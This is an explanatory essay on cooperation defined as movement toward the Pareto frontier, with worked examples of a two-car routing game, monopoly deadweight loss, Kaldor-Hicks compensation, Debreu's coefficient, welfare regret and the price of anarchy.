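# Cooperation as movement toward the Pareto frontier, and the removal of deadweight loss among agents

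## Outcomes, preferences and the Pareto frontier

In economics and game theory, cooperation often means that a group of agents reaches an outcome that leaves its members better off than if they had acted separately. An agent is any decision-maker with preferences over outcomes, whether a person, a firm, a state or an AI system. Two firms cooperate in this sense when they share a warehouse because neither can fill one alone, and so do two states that call off an arms race neither wanted. When a group misses such an outcome, some attainable value goes to none of its members, which economists call deadweight loss. There is no deadweight loss on the Pareto frontier, the set of attainable outcomes from which nobody can gain unless somebody else loses.

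The frontier is named after Vilfredo Pareto, an Italian engineer born in 1848 who turned to economics. *"Zero Sum," Framing Games, and Pareto* recounts that he wanted a way to judge economic changes without relying on anyone's view of fairness. The resulting test is limited, because a situation can be Pareto efficient and still seem rotten to many people. For example, one person may own nearly everything, and nobody can help the rest without making him worse off.

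Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, describe problems of cooperation as cases in which agents could improve their joint welfare but cannot easily do so. In one example, they ask whether drivers could adopt a joint policy that is a Pareto improvement over each planning a route alone, and whether a navigation app could bring it about. A game with two cars can illustrate the question.

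### Two cars, two routes

The game comes from Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*. Two self-driving cars each pick the autobahn (route A) or the beachfront road (route B). Route A is worth 6 to a car and route B is worth 2, but if both cars pick the same route they hold each other up, which costs each of them 3 on A and 2 on B. That gives four outcomes, with the first car's payoff written first:

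| | Second car takes A | Second car takes B |
|---|---|---|
| **First car takes A** | 3, 3 | 6, 2 |
| **First car takes B** | 2, 6 | 0, 0 |

The payoffs are utilities, numbers that represent how highly each car ranks the outcomes and gambles over them. Their scale and zero point are arbitrary. If we multiplied every payoff of the second car by ten, it would choose exactly as before, so we can't infer from the table that a 6 is as good for one car as for the other. For machines, that comparison may have no meaning. Sourbut and colleagues point out that the utility of an artificial system may describe only the preferences its behaviour embodies, with no wellbeing behind them.

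Suppose each car chooses only to maximize its own payoff. If the second car takes A, the first gets 3 from A and 2 from B. If the second takes B, the first gets 6 from A and 0 from B. Route A is better for the first car either way, and since the game is symmetric, it is also better for the second. Both therefore take A and each get 3. This pair of choices is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no agent gains by changing its own choice alone.

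A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one agent better off and none worse off. Whether one exists depends on the feasible set, which is all the outcomes the group could bring about with the actions and tools of agreement it has. If the cars can only pick a route outright, the feasible set has four outcomes, and none of the other three is a Pareto improvement on (3, 3). Sending one car to the beachfront leaves that car worse off by 1, and sending both there leaves each worse off by 3. So even with both cars on the congested autobahn, (3, 3) is efficient and lies on the Pareto frontier, together with (6, 2) and (2, 6).

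The cars could instead choose routes by a coin toss that both can see. On heads the first car takes the autobahn and the second takes the beachfront, and on tails they swap. Each car gets 6 half the time and 2 half the time, for an average of 4, which is better than 3. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a survey of how several learning systems interact, credits Robert Aumann's 1974 work with the idea of a signal that coordinates agents' actions. The car that loses the toss gets 2 on the beachfront but would get 3 by taking the autobahn anyway, so the coin works only if something makes that car follow the result.

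The coin helps because the cars share it. Suppose instead that each car randomises on its own and takes A with probability *p*. Both take A with probability *p*², which pays a given car 3. With probability *p*(1 − *p*) it has the autobahn to itself and gets 6, and with the same probability it has the beachfront to itself and gets 2. Its average is

3*p*² + 6*p*(1 − *p*) + 2*p*(1 − *p*) = 8*p* − 5*p*²,

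which peaks at *p* = 0.8 and is then worth 3.2. That is a fifth of the gain from the coin, because the cars still meet on the autobahn 64% of the time and on the beachfront 4% of the time. Nor would self-interested cars stay at these odds. Against a partner that takes A four times in five, taking A averages 3.6 and taking B averages 1.6, so each car would go back to always taking A.

With the shared coin, and some way to make the cars abide by it, the feasible set is much larger. Because the coin can be weighted, the frontier becomes the straight line from (6, 2) to (2, 6), on which the two payoffs add up to 8. A payoff of 6 for both is still out of reach, since they cannot both have the autobahn to themselves. The congested outcome, (3, 3), was efficient without the coin but now lies below the frontier, even though the roads and preferences have not changed. A claim that a group has reached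 its frontier therefore means little without specifying which tools of agreement the group has. Sourbut and colleagues mention that one could also model the coin as turning the game into a different game, in which each car chooses how to respond to the toss. The arithmetic is the same, but one has to keep the list of tools fixed when comparing outcomes.

### Cooperation as mutual gain

Sourbut and colleagues take cooperative success to mean mutual gains, "perhaps compared with some non-cooperative baseline", and equate mutual gains with Pareto improvements. The baseline is the outcome without the agreement, which for the two cars is (3, 3). *When cooperation is beneficial to all agents* (2026) similarly describes cooperation as consistent with individual rationality and as a way for agents to reach outcomes that none could reach alone.

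Each outcome can be plotted as a point on a graph, with the first car's payoff on the horizontal axis and the second car's on the vertical axis. A Pareto improvement is a move right, up, or both, but never left or down. The frontier is the upper-right edge of the feasible set, where no such moves remain. Cooperating means moving from the baseline toward that edge.

Some moves reach the frontier without being Pareto improvements. Suppose the second car gives up the autobahn for good. The pair moves from (3, 3) to (6, 2), which is on the frontier and raises the total from 6 to 8, but the second car loses 1. *"Zero Sum," Framing Games, and Pareto* makes the same distinction for redistribution. Taking money from the richest and giving it to the poor may well raise total welfare in the short term, but it is not a Pareto improvement, because the rich lose money.

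A move on this plot has a direction, which shows how the agents divide the gain, and a length, which shows how much of the available gain they realise. A fair coin takes the cars from (3, 3) to (4, 4), so they share the gain equally. A coin that gives the first car the autobahn three times in four takes them to (5, 3), where the first car has the whole gain and the second is exactly as well off as before. Both moves end on the frontier, but the second requires a car to cooperate when it gains nothing. *Multi-Agent Inverse Learning for Sensor Networks* (2025) notes that Pareto improvements in general can require this. If the cars toss the fair coin on half their journeys and both take the autobahn on the rest, they average 3.5 each, which is half as far in the same direction as (4, 4). Agents who all want to move may disagree about how to divide the gain, and they lose the gain while they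 disagree.

Because utility scales are arbitrary, we can't say that the move to (5, 3) is longer than the move to (4, 4). But a move that goes halfway to the frontier in a given direction is still halfway under any rescaling. Ranking outcomes that lie in different directions requires weights on the agents' utilities, which Sourbut and colleagues describe as an "orientation" that picks out particular points on the frontier.

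The choice of baseline matters as much as the frontier. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) measures improvement against a default outcome, and gives the example of two parties who would otherwise go to war over a territory. Many settlements would leave both parties better off than war, including some that one side accepts only because the other threatened to attack.

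*On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate with Populations of Socially Rational Agents* (2024) uses a weaker standard, under which two agents succeed if they do about as well as they would in some Pareto-optimal Nash equilibrium, meaning one that no other equilibrium beats for both agents. This makes sense when a game has a good equilibrium and a bad one, and the agents need to reach the good one. But the two-car game has only one equilibrium, so (3, 3) would count as success, and missing the extra point per car that the coin makes available would not count as a loss.

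Mutual gain also requires some overlap of interests, because no Pareto improvement exists when every gain to one agent is a loss to the other. Dafoe and colleagues argue that such pure conflict is rare, although AI research has studied it extensively through games such as chess and Go. Two players with two options each can face 144 distinct games, if games are distinguished only by how each player ranks the four outcomes. The overwhelming majority of these games contain some common interest. The two cars are a typical mixed case because they compete for the autobahn but both prefer not to meet on the beachfront.

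### Other meanings of the word

Many people use "cooperation" for something else. Brennan and Sayre-McCord (2018), in *On 'cooperation'*, observe that the term has various meanings across social, political, biological and economic theory, and that it is often unclear which aspect of an interaction a writer is referring to.

In much of game theory, "cooperate" is the name of a move in the prisoner's dilemma. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version (*Prisoner's Dilemma*, 1997), a prosecutor holds two robbers in separate cells. If one confesses and the other stays silent, the one who confesses goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison with the promise of early parole, and if both stay silent, they get off lightly. Each robber does better by confessing, whatever the other does, yet both prefer joint silence to joint confession. Game theorists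 call silence "cooperating" and confession "defecting". Albert Tucker came up with the prison sentences and the name because, according to the encyclopedia, he wanted to make an idea of Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher's accessible to an audience of psychologists.

Nida-Rümelin (2019), in *Cooperation*, turns the label into a definition. A cooperative action is the choice of the dominated strategy, the one that is worse for the agent whatever the other does, in an interaction of the same type as the prisoner's dilemma. This captures the possibility of an agent cooperating alone, which the outcome definition leaves out. The robber who stays silent while the other talks has cooperated, though he gets a long sentence. By the outcome definition, no cooperation took place, since one of the two is much worse off.

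But equating cooperation with the dominated strategy works poorly in other games. In the two-car game, the dominated strategy is the beachfront, and if both cars choose it they get (0, 0), the worst outcome in the table. Nida-Rümelin could correctly reply that this game falls outside the definition because it is not a prisoner's dilemma, but the cars still plainly have something to cooperate about. The stag hunt raises the same problem. In this story, which *Defining and Starting to Scale Cooperation* takes from Rousseau, hunters can catch a deer if they all hold their posts, but each may leave to chase a hare. A hunter who expects the others to stay does best by staying, so staying is not a dominated strategy, yet most people would call it cooperation.

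Sourbut and colleagues describe a way of modelling in which defection counts as cooperation. If the game already includes every means the agents have of reaching agreement, then defecting is the only thing to do in a "true" prisoner's dilemma, which trivially makes it the cooperative action. Agents with better means of cooperating would not be in that game. The researchers do not use this approach for their own measure because it conflates how far the agents' preferences agree with how well the agents work together. Still, the same move can be called both defection and cooperation, which is a fair reason not to define cooperation by the moves agents make.

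Philosophers of action have mostly studied how agents act together, and less what the agents gain or lose by it. Many of them hold that cooperation requires shared intentions. In *Cooperation*, published in the journal *Ethics*, Salomone-Sehr rejects that requirement because workers on an assembly line can cooperate without caring about, or even knowing, the firm's goals. Salomone-Sehr instead requires that the participants' activities interlock to serve a common purpose, and that no participant undermine another's agency, for instance by coercion or exploitation. On this account, two boxers in a clinch do not cooperate, because each is trying to frustrate the other. Prisoners of war whose captors force them to build a bridge do not cooperate with the captors, even if everyone there intends to build it. Commuters who steer around one another in a crowded station do cooperate, provided nobody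 coerces anyone. *Defining and Starting to Scale Cooperation* uses a stricter definition, which requires an intentional decision to reciprocate. Such a decision takes something like consciousness on both sides, so the definition excludes the useful arrangement between a person and their gut bacteria.

Some interactions are cooperative on an account of this type but not on the outcome definition, and others are the reverse. One of Salomone-Sehr's examples is Claude, a climber who would rather be left alone but follows a friend's instructions so as not to upset her. Salomone-Sehr holds that the two cooperate, but Claude gains nothing compared with climbing in peace, so there is no mutual gain. Conversely, exploited workers may be better off than the unemployed while their employer profits. The arrangement is then mutually beneficial, but Salomone-Sehr holds that, because it is exploitative,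 it is not cooperative.

The two-car game shows how easily the outcome definition can be met without cooperation in the everyday sense. Suppose each car has a faulty route planner that sends it to the beachfront one time in five, at random. This is independent randomising with *p* = 0.8, so the two faults together raise each car's average payoff from the baseline of 3 to 3.2, purely by luck. Or suppose the owner of the first car frightens the other owner into accepting the coin. The cars still move from (3, 3) to (4, 4), the same payoffs as if both owners had agreed freely. Coercion that pushes the victim below the baseline does not meet the definition, because it is not a Pareto improvement.

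Users of the outcome definition have reasons to accept this. Sourbut and colleagues wanted something they could calculate for AI systems, and found existing definitions often informal or inconsistent. Their measure of how well agents cooperate uses only the welfare the agents obtain, whether through commitments, communication, norms or institutions. An observer can apply it to a machine without first deciding whether the machine has intentions, let alone an agency that someone could undermine. But a measured gain is not by itself evidence that the agents worked together, because the observer still has to rule out chance and force separately.

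Dafoe and colleagues also wanted a technically precise scope for their proposed field, and they give a reason to doubt that anyone could cleanly exclude coercion. They define coercion as trying to get something from another through threats or force, but point out that punishment often sustains cooperation. A legal contract works because each party agrees in advance to a penalty for breaking it. A car that loses the toss and takes the beachfront because it would be fined for taking the autobahn is in the same position. Salomone-Sehr could answer that advance consent distinguishes these cases from coercion, but the payoffs do not represent consent.

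## What deadweight loss is and how it is measured

Deadweight loss is easiest to see in a market, where we can count gains and losses in money. Suppose a good has a single seller, who can make each unit for 20, and buyers will take *Q* units at a price of *P* = 140 − *Q*. This equation also gives the most anyone would pay for each successive unit, which is almost 140 for the first, 80 for the sixtieth, and 20 for the 120th. The price of the 120th unit just covers its cost, and any further unit costs more to make than anyone would pay for it.

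Surplus is the value of what a group produces minus its cost, summed over everyone counted. If the seller makes 120 units, the gap between value and cost falls steadily from 120 on the first unit to zero on the last, so the surplus is ½ × 120 × 120 = 7,200, the most that any output can yield.

But a seller who has to charge everyone the same price will not make 120 units, because selling that many means charging 20 and making no profit. Its profit on *Q* units is *Q*(120 − *Q*), which peaks at 60 units. The price is then 80 and the profit is 60 × 60 = 3,600. Buyers value these units at between 80 and 140 and pay 80 for each, so they gain ½ × 60 × 60 = 1,800 in total. The seller and buyers together get 5,400 of the possible 7,200, and nobody gets the other 1,800.

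The seller's profit is a transfer, meaning value that one agent loses and another gains. A buyer who would pay 100 keeps 20 when the price is 80, and would keep 80 if the price were 20. The higher price leaves her 60 worse off and the seller 60 better off. A buyer who would pay only 50 doesn't buy at 80, so the seller, who could have made the unit for 20, earns nothing from him. The 30 of value that the unit would have created is lost. Across the sixty units that the seller doesn't make, the gap between what buyers would pay and the cost falls from 60 to zero, so the total loss is ½ × 60 × 60 = 1,800. On a graph, this loss is the triangle between the demand line and the cost line over those sixty units.

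A tax can create the same triangle. If many competing sellers would otherwise charge 20, a tax of 60 per unit raises the price to 80, the treasury collects 3,600, and 1,800 in value is lost. Halving the tax to 30 cuts the loss to a quarter, or 450, because it halves both the number of lost sales and the largest gain lost on any one of them. Groups can also waste value by producing too much. A subsidy of 20 per unit would make the good free, so buyers would take 140 units. The last 20 would each cost 20 to produce but be worth less than that to buyers, for a total loss of 200.

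These figures compare the market with its best possible output. Hicks (1939), in *The Foundations of Welfare Economics*, insisted on this comparison over the more usual one with a competitive market, because the technology in some industries rules out perfect competition, while a best output always exists. The figures are also correct only if the 20 spent on a unit is what the labour and materials would be worth elsewhere. Hicks pointed out that this fails when competition elsewhere is imperfect, since workers there produce more than they earn. If the resources in each unit would have made goods worth 30 in another industry, the best output is 110 units, and the loss from stopping at 60 is 1,250.

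### The loss as room for a deal

The buyers and the seller could recover the missing 1,800 if the seller agreed to supply the good at cost in return for a lump sum, a payment that doesn't vary with how much anyone buys. The buyers would then have a surplus of 7,200 before paying the lump sum, against 1,800 under the monopoly, so they would pay up to 5,400. The seller needs at least 3,600 to match its present profit. Any sum within this 1,800-wide range, between 3,600 and 5,400, leaves both sides better off.

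The range is as wide as the deadweight loss because the lump sum only divides the extra surplus. A payment of 4,500, for instance, gives each side 900 more than it has now. Bargaining determines where in the range they settle. If there were no deadweight loss, the least the seller would accept would equal the most the buyers would pay, and they would have nothing to gain by negotiating.

Making every buyer better off is harder. Suppose each of the 120 buyers wants one unit, and they split a payment of 4,500 equally, at 37.50 each. Someone who values the good at 50 gains 30 from being able to buy it at cost, but after the 37.50 payment is 7.50 worse off than under the monopoly. For nobody to lose, buyers who value the good more have to pay more, so someone has to find out how much each buyer values it.

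A government could instead cap the price at 20. If the seller keeps producing at that price, the deadweight loss disappears, as it does under the deal, but the seller loses its whole profit of 3,600. The seller could also remove the loss on its own if it could charge each buyer the most that buyer would pay. It would then make all 120 units and keep the entire surplus.

| | Seller | Buyers | Total |
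|---|---|---|---|
| **One price, chosen by the seller** | 3,600 | 1,800 | 5,400 |
| **Price at cost, lump sum of 4,500** | 4,500 | 2,700 | 7,200 |
| **Price capped at cost** | 0 | 7,200 | 7,200 |
| **A separate price for each buyer** | 7,200 | 0 | 7,200 |

The last three arrangements all have zero deadweight loss, but only the deal with the lump sum is a Pareto improvement on the first row, so only it counts as cooperation in the sense of mutual gain.

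### Kaldor, Hicks and Scitovsky

The buyers gain 5,400 from the price cap, so they could pay the seller back its 3,600 and still be 1,800 ahead. The cap therefore passes the Kaldor-Hicks test, which requires that the winners could compensate the losers, whether or not they do. *Kaldor-Hicks compensation* notes that economists sometimes call this the potential Pareto improvement test for that reason, and that the imagined payments consist of goods or money. The test doesn't assume that one person can transfer utility to another.

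The test arose from a debate about the Corn Laws, the British restrictions on imported grain that Parliament repealed in 1846. According to *Welfare Economics*, an encyclopedia article, Roy Harrod argued in 1938 that the community's gain from repeal exceeded the landlords' loss only if one treated everyone affected as equal in some sense. Lionel Robbins had held that economists had no justification for treating people this way. Nicholas Kaldor replied in 1939 that the case for repeal did not depend on comparing one person's utility with another's.

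Hicks took up Kaldor's idea later that year. He compared the economist's problem to taking a temperature with many thermometers that all work on different principles. Averaging the readings requires choosing weights, and equal weights are only one option. Counting only changes that benefit some people and harm no one seemed safer, but almost any reform changes prices, which hurts either buyers or sellers. Hicks therefore widened his standard to include any reorganisation that would still leave a net advantage if the losers were compensated.

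He did not think this settled whether anyone should pay the compensation, a question of distribution on which he saw no generally acceptable principle. But he regretted that past reforms had usually gone through without compensation, so that economic progress had "accumulated a roll of victims". He advised judging each reform together with a scheme of compensation, including the cost of the scheme. Including that cost can change the verdict on the price cap. If the taxes needed to raise 3,600 for the seller would destroy more than 1,800 of value, the buyers cannot compensate the seller and still come out ahead.

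An obvious objection to the test is that a payment nobody makes doesn't help the seller. I think the reasonable reply is that passing the test shows only that a mutually beneficial deal is available, not that the parties have made one.

Tibor Scitovsky found a different problem in 1941. *Scitovsky Reversals and Practical Benefit-Cost Analysis* describes it this way: the test favours moving from one state to another, and then favours moving back. This can happen with only two people and two goods. A baker has two loaves and a dairy farmer has one cheese. Each would rather have one loaf and one cheese than two of either, but if they could have only one item, the baker would want a loaf and the farmer a cheese. A new policy then shifts resources from baking to dairying, which leaves the baker with one loaf and the farmer with two cheeses.

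The farmer has gained and the baker has lost, but the farmer could give the baker a cheese. The baker would then have one loaf and one cheese, which is better than the original two loaves, and the farmer would be back to one cheese, no worse off than before. The policy therefore passes the test, but so does repealing it. Repeal would gain the baker a loaf and lose the farmer a cheese, but the baker could give the farmer the extra loaf. The farmer would then have one of each, which is better than two cheeses, and the baker would still have one loaf.

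The reversal happens because the value of a change depends on who holds the goods when we value it. Waste doesn't explain it, since the baker and the farmer could not both gain from a swap in either state. Platts (1978), in *The Use of the Measures of Economic Surplus in Cost-Benefit Analysis*, describes Scitovsky's own remedy, a double test that also rejects a change if reversing it would pass the original test. This avoids the contradiction but leaves the two states unranked.

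Lawyers and philosophers have used the possibility of reversals to question cost-benefit analysis in general, while Platts remarks that analysts seldom check for them in practice. The monopoly example has no reversal. Bringing the monopoly back would give the seller 3,600 and cost the buyers 5,400, so the seller could not fully compensate them. This result depends on the assumption that what people would pay for the good does not depend on how much money they have left. A buyer who has just paid a large lump sum may want less of everything. Hicks noted that, for this reason, the compensation consumers would need is not exactly the area under the demand curve, although he thought the difference was usually slight.

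### Waste without money

Many groups have no common currency in which to add up gains, but one can still ask how much of what they have is being wasted. In *The Coefficient of Resource Utilization*, Debreu (1951) aimed to quantify the "dead loss" of any economic situation that is not Pareto efficient. Fèvre and Mueller, in *Toward a "Prodigious Revival of French Economics"?*, trace a little-known controversy over the phrase from 1943 to 1951, involving the economists Maurice Allais, François Divisia, Harold Hotelling and Debreu.

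Debreu's coefficient is the smallest fraction of the group's resources that, if used well, would leave every member at least as well off as now. A coefficient of 1 means the group wastes nothing.

Suppose one household has 9 units of grain and 1 of firewood, and another has 1 of grain and 9 of firewood. Each household's utility is √(*xy*), where *x* is its grain and *y* its firewood, so both have a utility of √9 = 3. They have reason to trade because, at the margin, the first would give up nine units of grain for one of firewood, while the second would give up only one-ninth of a unit. Hicks's condition for an efficient exchange is that these rates are equal, as they are if each household has 5 units of each good, which would give each a utility of 5.

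To find the coefficient, we shrink the total resources to a fraction *ρ*, which leaves 10*ρ* units of each good. Dividing these equally gives each household 5*ρ* units of each and a utility of 5*ρ*. This equals the present utility of 3 when *ρ* = 0.6, so six units of grain and six of firewood, divided equally, would leave both households as well off as they are now.

No smaller fraction would be enough. With these preferences, the households get the most from their resources when each holds the two goods in equal amounts. A household with a share *s* of everything then has a utility of 10*ρs*, and since the shares add up to 1, the two utilities can add up to at most 10*ρ*. They must add up to 6, so *ρ* cannot be below 0.6. The households are in effect wasting 40% of what they own. Debreu valued such waste at the prices associated with an efficient situation. Here grain and firewood would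 trade one for one at those prices, so the dead loss is worth 8 out of a total of 20.

This coefficient does not depend on how we write down the utilities. If we multiply the second household's utility by ten, or square it, the household still likes the same combinations of grain and firewood as much as its present holdings, so the coefficient does not change. It is therefore one of the few measures of waste that don't require comparing utility between agents.

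This measure depends on which resources we imagine taking away. If the households keep all the firewood and lose only grain, they can match their present utilities with 36% of the grain, because √0.36 = 0.6. To calculate it, we also need to know the households' preferences in some detail. And some groups have no stock of resources to shrink. Each car, for example, takes either the autobahn or the beachfront road, and a choice of route can't be cut to 60%.

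### Welfare regret

A welfare function combines the agents' utilities into one score for the group, and welfare regret is the best attainable score minus the score the group achieves. Sourbut and colleagues use the average of the utilities. The two cars' average utility is 3 when both take the autobahn and 4, the highest attainable, when one of them takes the beachfront. The welfare regret when both take the autobahn is therefore 1.

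Sourbut and colleagues distinguish this from the gap between 4 and 6. They call 6 the ideal welfare, the average the cars would get if each could somehow have the autobahn to itself. That gap of 2 comes from the cars' conflicting goals, and no amount of cooperative skill would close it.

Regret can be nearly as large as the range of payoffs, even when every agent acts sensibly for itself. Sourbut and colleagues prove this for games with two players, two actions and a single equilibrium. For example, suppose two agents each get 1 if both hold back and 0.01 if both grab. If only one grabs, it gets 1.01 and the other gets 0. Each agent gets 0.01 more by grabbing, whatever the other does, so both grab. The best possible average is 1 and they get 0.01, so the regret is 0.99, while the payoffs range from 0 to 1.01.

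Unlike Debreu's coefficient, regret depends on the numbers we choose to represent each agent's preferences. Multiply the second car's payoffs by ten, which leaves its behaviour unchanged:

| | Payoffs as before | Average | Second car's payoffs × 10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Both on the autobahn** | 3, 3 | 3 | 3, 30 | 16.5 |
| **First car has the autobahn** | 6, 2 | 4 | 6, 20 | 13 |
| **Second car has the autobahn** | 2, 6 | 4 | 2, 60 | 31 |
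| **Fair coin** | 4, 4 | 4 | 4, 40 | 22 |

Before the change, the group scores 4 whether the first car gets the autobahn, the second car gets it, or a fair coin decides. Afterwards, the only optimum is to give the autobahn to the second car every time. The coin now has a regret of 9, and giving the autobahn to the first car is worse than congestion.

When Sourbut and colleagues compare two agents' preferences, they first put the utilities on a standard scale. In their experiments they subtract an agent's average payoff and divide by the overall size of what remains, which would cancel the factor of ten. But they calculate welfare from the utilities before standardising them, so an agent with larger numbers still counts for more. They interpret the sizes of the utilities as a notion of fairness, so a figure for welfare regret includes a judgement about fairness.

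### The price of anarchy

Unlike welfare regret, which describes one outcome, the price of anarchy describes a whole system of incentives. It compares the best possible outcome with the worst one that self-interested agents could settle into. Sourbut and colleagues trace the idea to a 1999 paper by Elias Koutsoupias and Christos Papadimitriou. It is usually defined as the total cost in the worst Nash equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost.

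The standard illustration goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou. Many drivers have to get from one town to another by one of two roads. The wide road always takes an hour. The narrow road takes *x* hours, where *x* is the fraction of drivers who use it. The narrow road is never slower than the wide one, and it is faster whenever anyone stays off it. So everyone takes the narrow road, *x* is 1, and every trip takes an hour.

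A planner would send some drivers the other way. With a fraction *x* on the narrow road, the average trip takes

*x* · *x* + (1 − *x*) · 1 = 1 − *x* + *x*²

hours, which is lowest at *x* = ½ and then equals ¾. The price of anarchy is therefore 1 ÷ ¾ = 4/3. Half the drivers save half an hour each and the other half still take an hour, so the planner's division is even a Pareto improvement. It would not last without enforcement, because anybody on the wide road could save half an hour by switching.

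No road network, however complicated, can do worse than this under the following conditions. Each driver is a negligible part of the traffic and cares only about how long their own trip takes. The amount of traffic is fixed. The delay on each road is linear, with the form *af* + *b*, where *f* is the traffic on that road alone and neither *a* nor *b* is negative. Performance is measured by total travel time.

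The proof is short. Let *f* be the traffic on a road in equilibrium and *g* the traffic on it under the best plan. In equilibrium everyone is already on a quickest route, so if we hold the delays fixed at their equilibrium values, moving the drivers to the best plan would not reduce total time. Summed over all roads,

Σ *f*(*af* + *b*) ≤ Σ *g*(*af* + *b*).

The left side is the equilibrium cost. On each road, the term on the right exceeds the true cost under the best plan, *g*(*ag* + *b*), by *ag*(*f* − *g*). Since *g*(*f* − *g*) is at most *f*²/4, this excess is at most a quarter of the road's equilibrium cost. So the total equilibrium cost is at most the best cost plus a quarter of the equilibrium cost, and therefore at most 4/3 of the best cost. Pigou's narrow road reaches the limit because *b* is zero and the best plan halves its traffic.

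The condition on delays matters a great deal. Suppose the narrow road takes *x*¹⁰ hours, so that it runs freely until it is nearly full and then jams. Everyone still takes it and spends an hour. A planner who keeps about a fifth of the drivers off it can cut the average to about 0.28 hours, so the price of anarchy is about 3.5. Raising the power further makes the ratio as large as we like. The ratio can also be large in other games without such conditions. When the two agents both grab, they get a payoff of 0.01, while the best average payoff is 1, a ratio of 100.

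### When the measures disagree

In the two-car game without a coin, the congested outcome is Pareto efficient but still has a welfare regret of 1. This regret is not deadweight loss, because the cars cannot share the lost welfare unless they have a coin or some other means of taking turns or paying each other.

Different measures can also rank two wasteful outcomes differently. The households with grain and firewood now have utilities of 3 and 3, and a Debreu coefficient of 0.6. Suppose instead that the first household seizes 7 units of each good and burns the rest. The utilities are then 7 and 0, and the coefficient is 0.7, which means less waste by Debreu's measure. Regret in average utility also falls, from 2 to 1.5. But if the group's score is the utility of its worse-off member, the best attainable score is 5, and regret rises from 2 to 5. Debreu's coefficient takes each household's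 utility as given and measures the smallest share of the group's resources that could provide it, so a household with zero utility adds nothing to the resources needed.

The triangle in the monopoly example has a related weakness. It values a unit at what somebody would pay, and a person may offer only 25 for a medicine because 25 is all they have. If the price is too high for them, their exclusion adds just 5 to the measured loss. Hicks complained that Alfred Marshall and Pigou, who did add up people's satisfactions, ignored the difference in what money is worth to rich and poor, even though their own principles seemed to require them to account for it.

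Moving the zero point changes a ratio but not a difference. If every trip in Pigou's example begins on a shared road that always takes an hour, the drivers average 2 hours and could average 1¾. The average loss is still a quarter of an hour, but the price of anarchy falls from 4/3 to 8/7. This is a serious problem for utilities, because their zero point is arbitrary. Adding 10 to every payoff in the two-car game lowers the ratio of the best average to the congested one from 4/3 to 14/13 and leaves the regret at 1. Multiplying every payoff by ten instead leaves the ratio at 4/3 and raises the regret to 10.

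The price of anarchy can also be high for a group that is doing as well as it can. In the stag hunt, let a share of the deer be worth 6 to each hunter and a hare be worth 2. If every hunter holds their post, they get the deer and their regret is zero. But everyone chasing hares is also an equilibrium, and the price of anarchy uses the worst equilibrium, so it compares 6 with 2. Sourbut and colleagues regard this as a merit because it captures the danger that agents with the same interests will settle into the wrong equilibrium. Their own measure of how capable a group is at cooperating is a scale with welfare at the worst equilibrium at the bottom and the best attainable welfare at the top. For the cars, that scale runs from 3 to 4, so if individually rational cars average 3.5, they are halfway up.

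### The comparison with a perfect engine

All of these measures need some notion of the best a group could do. One essay in *Geometric Utilitarianism*, a sequence on the forum LessWrong, explores whether economics has an equivalent of the Carnot engine, the idealised machine in thermodynamics that turns as much heat into work as any engine could. The equivalent would be the most efficient way for agents to coordinate when each is free to refuse. On this analogy, an economy wastes value because nobody can steer individual agents, just as an engine wastes heat because nobody can steer individual particles.

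The essay offers bargaining over joint policies as its candidate. A joint policy specifies what every agent will do in response to everything it might observe, so the options include every contract, threat, institution and technology the agents could come up with. If the agents could search all of these and agree on one, they would not overlook any improvement that a voluntary scheme could offer. This follows almost directly from how broadly the essay defines the options.

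The result can still fall short of what a planner would choose. In the essay's example, Alice decides how to split $100 with Bob, who has nothing she wants and no power over the outcome. A planner might want Bob to have some of the money, but no voluntary scheme will give him any unless Alice wants that too. The essay concludes that the greatest possible efficiency of voluntary arrangements is sometimes below 100%. But if Alice keeps everything, no value is lost, because Bob cannot gain a dollar unless she loses one. There is a shortfall only if the welfare function values a dollar more when Bob has it than when Alice does. This is welfare regret without deadweight loss, and calling it inefficiency makes the analogy with wasted heat look closer than it is.

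The analogy is also loose because bargaining has no formula like Carnot's, which gives an engine's maximum efficiency from two temperatures. For example, an engine that runs between 600 and 300 kelvin can turn at most half its heat into work. What bargaining can achieve depends instead on what each agent would get by refusing. *Thermal Macroeconomics* (2024) develops a more literal version of the comparison, in which an economy has an entropy, interpreted as its aggregate utility, and a temperature that is high when an extra unit of money adds little to that utility. Its counterpart of the Carnot cycle is a trader who makes money from temperature differences between economies. The theory has a second law, which restricts the direction in which economic states can change, but it leaves out production, consumption and labour, and it doesn't address how well a group could cooperate.

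The essay concedes that nobody could carry out the ideal bargain. The number of policies open to a single agent is the number of actions available at each step, raised to the power of the number of possible observation sequences. With two possible actions, two possible observations and ten steps, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 such sequences and 2¹⁰²⁴ policies, a number with 309 digits. The essay therefore considers intelligence, meaning the ability to find good options at all, a much tighter limit on economic efficiency than agents' freedom to refuse.

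## Why groups of agents stop short of the frontier

A group can miss a better outcome because nobody thinks of it, but groups also miss better outcomes that every member can see. Sometimes each member gains by doing something other than what the group needs, or nobody can tell what the others will do. Members may also hide what they know about themselves, or be unable to make promises that others would believe.

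### Private incentives

Suppose four players each hold 10 units and decide how much to put into a common pot. The pot grows by a factor of 1.6, and the players share it equally, regardless of who contributed. If everyone contributes everything, the pot grows from 40 to 64 and each player ends up with 16. If nobody contributes, each player keeps 10.

A player who puts in one unit adds 1.6 to the pot but gets back a quarter of that, or 0.4. The remaining 1.2 goes to the other three players. Each unit therefore makes the group 0.6 richer and the contributor 0.6 poorer, whatever the others do. If players care only about their own holdings, they all contribute nothing and the group forgoes a gain of 24.

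| Players who contribute everything | Each contributor ends with | Each non-contributor ends with | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | – | 10 | 40 |
| **1** | 4 | 14 | 46 |
| **2** | 8 | 18 | 52 |
| **3** | 12 | 22 | 58 |
| **4** | 16 | – | 64 |

This is the prisoner's dilemma with more players. If only one or two players contribute, they end up with less than the 10 they started with, but if three contribute, each of them gets 12. Any three players could therefore profit from an agreement to contribute, even if the fourth refused to join. But each player would rather be the one who refuses, because that player gets 22.

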